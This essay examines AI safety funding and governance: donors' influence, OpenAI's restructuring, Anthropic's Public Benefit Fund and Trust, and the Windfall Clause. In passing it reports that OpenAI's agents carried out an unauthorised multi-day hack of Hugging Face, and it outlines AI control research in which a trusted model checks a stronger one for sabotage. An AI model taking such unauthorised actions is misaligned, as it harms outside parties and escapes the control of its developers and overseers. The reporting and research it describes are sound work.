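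Donors have paid people to disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest about AI with $225,000 in prizes. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing from low interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, and a smaller prize went to one arguing that the chance of it arriving by 2043 was below 1%. But even a funder that welcomes disagreement still chooses the questions. This contest covered when powerful AI would come and how dangerous it would be, so an essay on who should control welfare software would not have qualified.

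A more recent case shows that funders can react to what grantees say. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation from an alignment researcher because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund objected to the statements rather than to a research result, and most funders would reserve the right to do the same, but other grantees will have noticed the withdrawal. The organisation that runs the fund also admitted that it had not forwarded some applications its outside evaluators had recommended. Using outside evaluators spreads decisions among more people only if the organisation accepts their advice.

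### What the donors got right

Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna paid for AI safety research when hardly any government or company would. They could not have expected public gratitude, because most people had never heard of the problem. Berger, who was then working on other causes at Open Philanthropy, says he doubted the problem was as important as his colleagues thought.

Companies later took up only some of the work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% dealt with better ways to use human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. Another 24% dealt with interpreting what happens inside a model. For one paper, researchers deliberately built small models that misbehave so that they could test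 remedies. None of the papers covered risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or how to control a model that might be working against its developer.

The count misses unpublished research, and companies have had two years since to fill the gaps. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded, developed the idea of AI control when the companies had published no papers on it. In one typical approach, a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's work for sabotage. Under the discovery argument, foundations exist to fund work like Redwood's, on a problem that had no customers yet.

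By 2026 the problem was much less hypothetical. OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on Coefficient Giving's money. Without a donor, a group able to investigate might not have existed, or would have had to rely on industry money.

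The incident supports the donors' early concern that AI systems would act in ways their developers had not authorised. It does not show that AI will cause human extinction, or that the donors chose the best projects. The donors also deserve less than full credit for foreseeing it, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund when it was small.

Researchers who study present harms also complain that few audits of AI systems are published. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for an auditing organisation, counted fewer than twenty audits and assessments published in ten years on AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia. They had audited one system that was meant to score 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm, but in practice detected poverty. Their client received the report in March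 2020 and never released it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard stand to gain from more funding for audits, but they are right that these families had a strong claim to attention. An AI safety donor could answer that a global catastrophe would hurt these families too. That justifies spending a lot on catastrophic risks, but it is a poor reason to spend almost nothing on the systems that already score their children, since an audit costs very little by the standards of this field.

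### Companies, governments and rival foundations

Company safety teams can study the newest models from the inside and have far more computing power than a nonprofit, but their employer can close them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team that would work on controlling systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders left. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect safety research that did little for their reputation, products or legal compliance. Companies also fund outside safety research, but with less money. An industry fund that began with about $10 million in 2023 announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026.

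The British government has gone further than most, setting aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models and also funds research through its Alignment Project. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, that programme had more than £27 million, or $34 million, by February 2026. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million. Unlike a private donor, the government that answers for the institute is elected.

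But public money covers only part of the Alignment Project. OpenAI supplied $7.5 million, about a fifth of its funding, and Anthropic, Microsoft and several charitable funders also contributed. OpenAI said its money would not affect which projects the institute selects. Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution was nearly five times as large as the project's total funding.

Other foundations have started coalitions with different priorities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI, in which ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, have promised $500 million over five years. Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Current AI, a partnership of the French government, foundations and companies such as Google,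 started at a Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million to build open data and tools that serve the public.

These coalitions fund a wider range of questions, and they are closer than Coefficient Giving to the concerns of people whom AI already affects. They don't replace Coefficient Giving, though, because Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, and neither coalition concentrates on keeping advanced systems under control. Their work overlaps somewhat, since the Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave $450,000 for meetings at which leading scientists from different countries discuss risks from AI. But spreading decisions across ten foundation boards instead of one still gives the public, including poor families, no vote on who sits on them.

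### Does the field still need donors?

AI safety fitted the discovery argument well until about 2022. Since then, the handover the argument relies on has been uneven. Companies have taken over much of the research that also improves their products, while governments have taken over some of the testing but little of the rest. Warren Weaver planned the Rockefeller Foundation's exit from molecular biology as public money arrived, but Coefficient Giving is expanding its AI safety funding because it thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away and that waiting for governments would be too risky.

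That is a reasonable response to an emergency, but the field depends less on any one donor than it did after FTX collapsed. According to Manifund, funders other than Coefficient Giving expect to give about $850 million in 2026. Even if a third of that never arrives, the rest will match everything the listed donors gave in 2025. But new organisations might struggle to raise the money quickly, and $250 million of it would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI, one of the companies that researchers need to examine.

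Donors are now most useful where companies have a conflict of interest and governments have not acted. They can pay for outside investigations of AI companies, research that might delay a profitable product, and audits that a ministry would prefer not to publish. This is a good reason to have private donors, but it is closer to the pluralism argument than to the discovery argument, and it holds only if there are several donors. Redwood could investigate OpenAI partly because it did not depend on OpenAI's money. By the same reasoning, research on whether Coefficient Giving has chosen the right problems needs a different funder.

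## Who controls the charitable wealth held in AI company shares?

The richest of the new funders hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that independent researchers most need to examine. A charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, whereas Anthropic owns its fund, which it announced in October 2026 as the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

Each pool of charitable wealth is large enough to dominate almost any field it enters. Outsiders therefore need to know who appoints the people in charge, who can remove them, who can sue them and what they must disclose.

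### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their money. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's proposed restructuring because they enforce charities' duties on the public's behalf, and a charity can't simply hand its assets to investors. Delaware had jurisdiction because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, and California because OpenAI has its headquarters there. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October.

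The profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and gave up its claim to profits above the caps in exchange for about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the warrant pays out only if the company is worth more than about $5 trillion in 2040, assuming it issues no new shares.

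It is hard to say whether the charity got a fair price. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the old caps had entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion that the company ever paid out:

| Total paid out | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share at 26%, before the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
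| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these numbers, the exchange helps the charity if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but costs it trillions if AI transforms the economy. People who have lost their livelihoods to AI would also need the money most in the second case. OpenAI can answer that some investors had made their funding conditional on a restructuring, and that even a generous claim on the company would have been worth nothing if it ran out of money. That is a fair argument for some exchange, but it doesn't justify the terms of this one.

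### The attorneys general's conditions

A 26% stake would not normally let its owner choose a whole board. The Foundation can do so because the restructuring gave it special voting rights, which the attorneys general insisted on along with several other protections:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.
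- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can demand changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair can observe the company's board but can't sit on it. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to be someone who did not sit on the company's board.
- The company must tell Delaware's attorney general before it makes major changes to its governance.

These are unusually strong powers for a charity to have over a company, and they go well beyond anything Congress obtained from Rockefeller. But the overlap between the two boards weakened them. At first, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee, was also a director of the company. If the Foundation's board had voted on whether to dismiss the company's board for recklessness, nearly all its members would have been judging their own conduct.

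In September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board. He would satisfy the condition if he stayed off the company's board. Christiano, a respected safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, is well qualified to question its management. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI in 2017, and later one of the first trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic. Even directors sought for their independence tend to have ties to the field's main institutions.

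Overlapping boards should make directors harder to mislead. Directors who sit only on the charity's board depend on managers to tell them what the company is doing, and managers may not. Fortune (2026) reported that former OpenAI directors testified in court that Sam Altman had misled them. But directors who sit on both boards are also more likely to have approved whatever went wrong.

### Is it a public charity or a private foundation?

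Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity, not a private foundation. If it keeps that status, it is not subject to the 5% payout rule or the 20% limit on business holdings that apply to private foundations.

The difference is worth billions of dollars a year. Ransohoff estimates that the Foundation's stake is worth $220 billion, so a 5% payout would be $11 billion. The Foundation would also have to reduce its 26% stake, unless it persuaded the tax authorities that it held the shares to advance its mission and not as an investment.

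A charity can keep its public charity status by showing that at least a third of its support over five years came from the general public. The test counts gifts and dividends but excludes the value of shares the charity already owns and any profit from selling them. So a charity with $220 billion of shares that paid no dividends could pass by raising $3 million over five years, if $1 million of it came from donors who gave no more than $60,000 each. Public charity status is therefore very weak evidence of public control over the Foundation.

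### Pledges and grants

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health and to "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. It later promised to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and it has pledged $250 million to deal with economic disruption. A billion dollars is less than 0.5% of its stake, and at $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend.

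The grants are smaller still. In December 2025 the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits in a first large round, an average of about $195,000 each. The resilience grants it was finalising in June 2026 would add more than $130 million. Together the two rounds come to less than 1% of the $25 billion.

Some of the delay is reasonable. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and a charity that tried to give away $11 billion in its first year with hardly any staff would probably waste much of it. The Foundation was still advertising jobs in August 2026. Its website lists three priority programmes, for life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. It does not list one for economic disruption, which is probably the subject on which poorer people have the most immediate claim.

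OpenAI asked outsiders what the charity should do. In April 2025 it appointed an advisory commission led by Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors. Its members included the farm workers' leader Dolores Huerta. The commission consulted community groups and reported in July, and OpenAI then announced the $50 million fund that paid for the December grants. This was better than no consultation, but OpenAI chose the commissioners and was free to ignore them. They also finished their work before the restructuring settled how much money the charity would control.

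### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued it in 2024. He claimed, among other things, that its leaders had breached a charitable trust by using a nonprofit for private gain. According to Fortune, a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026.

The verdict went against one donor's claims about past events. It did not establish that the 26% stake was a fair price or that the Foundation's directors are doing their duty now. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so they can still enforce the conditions they negotiated.

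The case also shows how few people can sue a charity. Musk could try because he had been a donor, and he also had a competitive motive because he runs a rival AI company. The Foundation exists to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, but courts don't let a person sue a charity merely because she belongs to the public it is supposed to serve. Someone who loses her job because of AI has to rely on the attorney general of California or Delaware, an elected official who has many other cases and whom most of humanity can't vote for.

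### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's promises are worth slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation's stake, at least on paper. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and at that price they come to about $248 billion:

| Pool | Shares | Value at $83 | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | In a company that Anthropic owns |
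| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Pledged, but many employees can't transfer most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match | More than 550 million | $46 billion | Set aside by Anthropic |
| Founders' pledge | About 1,350 million | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that the pools add up to roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, but the share counts above suggest about 18%. Almost three-quarters of that value either still belongs to the company or depends on a promise that the founders can withdraw.

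David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that Anthropic had put 20% of its equity "in an LLC", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. In fact only the Fund's 5% is in an LLC, but Sacks was right that nobody can yet tell whether it will serve the public good.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose a wholly owned LLC over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic is especially concerned about workers who lose out to AI, and had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem.

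This flexibility is useful because an LLC can pay everyone in a declining occupation, whereas a charity would have to consider whether each recipient was needy enough to count as a charitable cause. But Anthropic owns the LLC, so Anthropic has so far only moved its own shares into its own subsidiary. The public has no claim on those shares until the Fund gives something away.

Outsiders also don't know who will run the Fund. Anthropic has promised to say more about the Fund's governance in the coming months. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), a report on the fine print of Anthropic's share listing, adds that the company has announced no timetable for distributing the money. The Fund was only about a month old by then, so this isn't much of a fault yet. Still, Anthropic will write the rules itself, and no attorney general has negotiated with it over them, whereas two negotiated with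 OpenAI.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the Fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first step would come at $124.50. The Fund's existing shares would then be worth about $105 billion, and 2% of a company worth $2.25 trillion would add $45 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could therefore more than double the Fund, from $70 billion to $150 billion, though the board can decline to add anything.

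Vijar Kohli, a software investor, complained that the Fund would give votes to whoever ran it. This is probably mistaken, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, and Anthropic's founders already have a majority of the general shareholder vote. Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public, which would leave no one in charge of them.

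### The employee match

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. According to Canelakes, the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion when the shares were trading at about $95. If both figures are right, the company is adding about $2.30 for each dollar employees pledge, which implies that longer-serving staff made roughly two-thirds of the pledges by value.

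This is the best of the four pools in one respect, because many employees choose the causes and no single board can cut off a whole field. But the employees work in the same offices, and many share the same advisers. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, says interviews with employees and institutions point towards effective altruist and AI safety organisations as likely recipients. The employees' decisions may therefore be less independent than one would expect from so many people. Outsiders will also find it hard to trace the gifts employees make through donor-advised funds.

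### The founders' pledge

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the seven co-founders' 80% pledge and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The company's filing for its share listing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. Restrictions also prevent the founders from selling or giving away most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

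The pledge would greatly reduce the founders' wealth but need not reduce their control of Anthropic. The founders' jointly owned company holds one special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A founder keeps a say over that share as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At $83 a share, the average founder has about $20 billion of shares. That founder could give away $19.6 billion, keep $400 million, and have as much say over Anthropic as before.

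Letting founders donate their wealth but keep control has some merit. Otherwise, founders who cared about safety would have a reason to hold on to their money, and any votes they gave up might pass to investors who cared less. But someone who worries about concentrated wealth should presumably also worry about concentrated power, which the pledge does not reduce.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

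The Long-Term Benefit Trust also limits the founders' control. It owns a special class of share that lets it remove directors and elect most of Anthropic's board. It makes no grants and does not run the Public Benefit Fund. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it argued that company law normally pushes directors towards shareholders' interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Public benefit status lets directors consider other people's interests but does not make directors answerable to those people. The Trust was meant to provide some of that accountability, and its legal purpose is the same as Anthropic's.

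Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it has kept that promise. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs a further approval. The founders control the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could elect directors who would.

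Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors by majority vote, to one-year terms renewable without limit. They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before making an appointment. One of the five seats was vacant when the company filed its prospectus. The four trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, a global-health executive who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. According to Anthropic, they own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time. In this respect they are better placed than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, whose charity's wealth grows with the company's value.

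The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership supports his view, because the original trustees included the safety researcher Paul Christiano and none of the current four is a safety researcher. However, trustees can take technical advice, and people who have run a central bank or sat on a court may be better than safety researchers at saying no to a powerful institution.

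His more serious point is that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic had always planned a way to override it, and the 2023 announcement described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the Trust, says that the required supermajority grows over time, as experience with the Trust accumulates and the technology becomes more powerful.

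It is sensible to have a way to correct the Trust, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise ruin the company without answering to anyone. But the founders can't be relied on to use it only for that purpose. They need employees' support, which is a check on them, though probably a weak one in a crisis. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all of its employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Many of them were expecting to sell shares at a high price. Anthropic's employees now have much more money at stake, including money they have pledged to charity.

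*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter that Fortune described in June, questions the approach of letting a mission's guardians override investors. Fortune counts only three companies that have ever done this. After Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an independent board kept authority over the ice-cream maker's social mission, and the two sides later sued each other. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their own seats within days. Anthropic's guardians have not yet faced an open conflict. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but in none of them has a guardian resisted a determined owner and won.

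### Who can hold the deciders to account?

| | Who appoints the deciders? | Who can remove them? | Who can sue? | What can outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its existing directors | Its own directors, or a court in an extreme case | Mainly the attorneys general | A yearly return with assets and grants, and the 2025 conditions |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Not announced, but Anthropic owns it | Presumably Anthropic's board | Anthropic's shareholders, within limits | Its shareholding, with more promised |
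| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing trustees | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a term; shareholders can also change the Trust | Anthropic, and groups of shareholders with a large and long-held stake | The trustees' names and their main powers |
| Employees' gifts | Each employee decides | Nobody | Attorneys general, once a charity has the money | Often only the total held by a host charity |
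| Founders' gifts | Each founder decides | Nobody | Nobody, while the pledge is revocable | Whatever the founders choose to publish |

Shareholders' right to sue is narrower than it appears in the table. In Delaware, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit and public purpose only if they own 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A hedge fund could easily qualify, but a person whose benefits claim an AI system wrongly refused could not bring this kind of suit without owning that much stock. Shareholders are also the people most likely to complain that the company has done too much for the public.

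Proving that Anthropic had done too little to benefit society would be difficult. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. A company can claim to serve humanity either by delaying a profitable model to prevent harm or by releasing it to cure disease. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in the same article, thinks the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

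The disclosure rules for public benefit corporations are weak too. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment firm, notes that these companies must report on their public purpose only every two years and only to shareholders, with no outside review. Anthropic says it will publish a public-benefit report, which goes further than the law requires. Variant adds that shareholders of an ordinary public benefit corporation can drop the status by a simple majority. Anthropic's founders alone hold a majority of the general vote, but charter changes normally also need the board's approval, and the Trust elects most of the board.

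The people the money is supposed to help have no vote in any of the five arrangements in the table. A public official can act for them in at least one case, the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody has that role for Anthropic's Fund, because it is an LLC owned by the company rather than a charity, and its gifts are legally the company's own spending.

### Money that grows with the company

Owning shares in an AI company could discourage a foundation from funding research that might hurt the company, even if everyone involved were selfless. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation considers a $10 million study of whether chatbots harm teenagers, and a damning result would lower OpenAI's value by 1%. That result would cost the Foundation's endowment $2.2 billion, more than twice what it promised to spend in 2026. A director who cared only about curing diseases would have a sincere reason to fund something else.

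Anthropic's Fund has a similar but more complicated problem. If the share price were $120, an embarrassing finding could keep the shares from reaching $124.50, the price at which the board may add $45 billion. The people who run the Fund might reasonably believe that $45 billion for displaced workers would do more good than another study of how AI displaces them.

Both companies present this link as an advantage. OpenAI said when it restructured that the more the company succeeds, the more money its charity will have. Anthropic points out that its growth can increase the share of the company that goes to the public good. They are right that a charity with a fixed endowment would miss out on the gains from AI, which may be enormous. But the prospect of more money doesn't explain why the body that receives it should also decide which of the company's harms deserve study.

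The conflict is sharpest when the recipients' job is to scrutinise the company. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local newsrooms, and some of the new money also goes to newsrooms and researchers. A reporter who covers a school district's contract with OpenAI will probably not soften the story because of a grant, but her editor might choose a different subject, and the story would never be published. Researchers who study AI's effect on jobs face the same pressure if their next grant depends on Anthropic's $200 million.

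Companies can fairly reply to critics that a chemical company that paid nothing to study its own pollution would deserve more blame than one that paid for such research, and that AI companies that kept all their profits would be worse than either. This is a good argument for making companies pay for research, but a poor one for letting them choose who does it. OpenAI conceded as much when it gave money to the British government's Alignment Project and let others choose the projects.

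Some charitable spending also helps AI companies sell their products. Anthropic has pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help them use AI. The OpenAI Foundation's civil-society programme aims to help communities benefit from AI "now and at scale". This help may greatly benefit a food bank, for example, and also turn it into a customer. Anthropic acknowledges that its discounts for nonprofits have commercial value as well as public benefit, which is why it keeps them in the company and out of the Fund.

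Anthropic has also ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This restriction is useful, and an ordinary LLC would not have it. But it doesn't apply to the rest of the company, which in 2026 gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It also wouldn't stop the Fund from paying a think tank for research that legislators then read, as donors to AI safety have done for years.

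Using money from one company to study another also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's employees may soon pay for a large share of the research on whether OpenAI's models are safe, and Anthropic would profit if that research found they were not. Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, funds Redwood Research through Coefficient Giving, and Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents. There is no sign that this affected the findings, and METR, another nonprofit, worked on the same incident. But anyone who would discount a report paid for by OpenAI has some reason, though a weaker one, to question a report funded by an investor in its main rival.

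## Who should govern the benefits of transformative technology?

Even if Anthropic's Fund never lets its parent company's interests affect a grant, Anthropic will still have decided how much of its gains to share, who receives them, and who makes these decisions in future. An arrangement can be generous or fair in one of these respects but not in the others. For example, a parliament could tax AI companies heavily and spend all the revenue on its country's pensioners, or a company could give away a tiny sum but send it to the poorest people in the world and let them elect the trustees. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing as only one of several meanings of democratising AI. A company could share a great deal of money and still make every decision itself.

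### Who should get $3.7 billion?

Canelakes valued the Fund's shares at about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November 2026. The Fund has no duty to pay anything out, but if it spent 5% a year, as private foundations must, that would be about $3.7 billion.

| Recipients | Number | Amount each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone living in the United States | About 340 million people | About $11 |
| Everyone in extreme poverty worldwide | About 800 million people | About $4.60 |
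| The poorest households | 3.7 million households | $1,000 |

Extreme poverty here means living on less than $3 a day at American prices, the World Bank's threshold. The figures exclude the cost of delivering the money.

Equal shares would hardly change anyone's life. Transfers of $1,000 per household would, but if the poorest households have five members each, the money would reach 18.5 million people a year, about 2% of those in extreme poverty, and reaching all of them once would take 43 years. Concentrating the money is easier to defend if we compare complaints one at a time, because a family left out this year misses the $23 it would have received under equal shares, which is far less than the $977 that a family receiving $1,000 would lose under equal shares. The Fund would still need a fair way to choose among equally poor families, such as a lottery.

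All of this assumes that the worst-off are the poorest people in the world. If they are the poorest Americans, the $1,000 transfers would go to roughly the bottom 3% of American households. Each transfer would add about 3% to the income of a family of four at the federal poverty line. Prices in the poorest countries are often less than half of American prices, so the same transfer there would give a family of five at the World Bank's poverty line more than a third more to live on. A donor who keeps the money in America therefore needs to believe that she owes much more to her own society than to foreigners.

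Anthropic might instead put displaced workers first. If 500,000 Americans lost their jobs to AI, each could receive $7,400, although some would still be better off than a cleaner who kept her job. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to a chatbot would probably get nothing under any of these rules, because she is neither American nor poor enough to qualify.

### Gifts from founders and companies

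On 19 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its Fund, Elon Musk offered the public a more direct benefit. NDTV Profit's *'First Of Many'* (2026) reproduced his X post, which said that in the following year he would give "one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America". SpaceX is an AI company as well as a rocket company. Report's *Elon Musk says he will give SpaceX share to 'every kid'* (2026), which relayed CNN's coverage, put the gift at about $10.7 billion for 73 million children. Musk did not explain how the shares would reach them or whether every child would qualify.

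In November Musk doubled the offer. SpaceX would give each child one share in December, and he would give another in June 2027. AFP's *Elon Musk says he will give two SpaceX shares to 'every child'* (2026) valued the two gifts together at $18.6 billion, or $255 per child.

Musk owns 38% of SpaceX, according to The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026). At the October valuation of $2 trillion, his own gift would be about 1.4% of that holding. Other shareholders would bear most of the cost of the company's contribution. Together, the children would own about 1% of SpaceX, far too little to influence it.

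One advantage of the offer over most philanthropy is that families can sell the shares they receive and spend the money on whatever they need, without applying to anyone. Musk recommended keeping the shares but did not require it. He still chooses the amount, the recipients and the timing. A billionaire's child would get the same $255 as a child in a homeless shelter, and an unemployed adult without children would get nothing.

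That adult is no worse off than if Musk had kept his shares, but this doesn't help her if she needs an income and voluntary gifts are the only way of sharing the gains. She can't vote for a larger gift or challenge a broken promise. The amount also depends on the market. SpaceX shares fell from about $146 to $127 between the offer and its expansion, and Anthropic's swung by more than $30 in their first three days of trading.

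Founders can act faster than legislatures and give to people abroad. They can also influence the debate about alternatives to their own gifts. CNA reported that part of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million for addressing economic disruption will fund the exploration of new ways to distribute AI's gains. Some of these would take money from OpenAI's shareholders, including the Foundation itself, so independent researchers should examine the same options.

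### The Windfall Clause

A company can also bind itself before it has much to give. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign contracts to donate part of their profits if these ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Their illustrative rates work like tax brackets:

| Part of a year's profit, measured against world output | Share donated |
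|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit equalled 2% of world output would donate about a tenth of that profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profit had reached 1% of world output.

The promise appeals to companies because they make it while such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper of the same name, imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounting future costs by 10% a year, they put the expected cost as of 2019 at about $650 million. Their assumptions seem to give nearly $1.1 billion, but either sum would be manageable for a large technology company.

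By the same reasoning, the best time to ask companies to sign may have passed. If a company now had a 10% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2035, signing would cost its shareholders about $230 billion, or 15% of what Anthropic was worth when it listed its shares. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that companies would be less willing to sign as huge profits became more likely.

OpenAI's caps on investors' returns resembled a Windfall Clause until 2025, when its nonprofit accepted shares in their place. The case shows that a company can reopen an advance promise when the promise begins to look expensive, though it doesn't prove that every such promise will fail. The attorneys general had a say in the change because OpenAI's promise was to a charity, and a Windfall Clause would need an equally strong enforcer.

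A company might also try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary, or by selling its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the whole corporate group and count the sale price as profit. These are sensible answers, but a company that owes $488 billion a year can afford a very long legal dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that such a company would be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and that the rule of law might not hold.

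O'Keefe and colleagues are less definite about who would distribute the money. The public might elect some of the decision-makers, or individuals might gain the right to sue over mismanagement, a right that a laid-off worker does not have against the OpenAI Foundation. But they also suggest letting companies influence the spending to encourage them to sign. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the Clause would mainly benefit managers and weaken ordinary corporate control. A chief executive who expected to direct hundreds of billions of dollars would have another reason to race for the money. Using independent distributors would remove most of that incentive, but it would also remove one of the managers' reasons to sign.

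The Clause could help the worker in Manila much more than an American tax would, because its distributors could pay people anywhere. She might accept it as an addition to other help but could reasonably reject it as the main arrangement, since AI could destroy her occupation long before any company's profit reached 1% of world output. The Clause also doesn't change who controls the technology. Even if companies paid in shares, O'Keefe and colleagues would make those shares non-voting.

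### Taxes and public spending

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better than their proposal, because democratic governments have more legitimacy and stronger means of enforcement. A legislature doesn't need a company's consent to tax it. It can also combine the three decisions in the ordinary way, by setting the rate, deciding who qualifies for help and then facing the voters.

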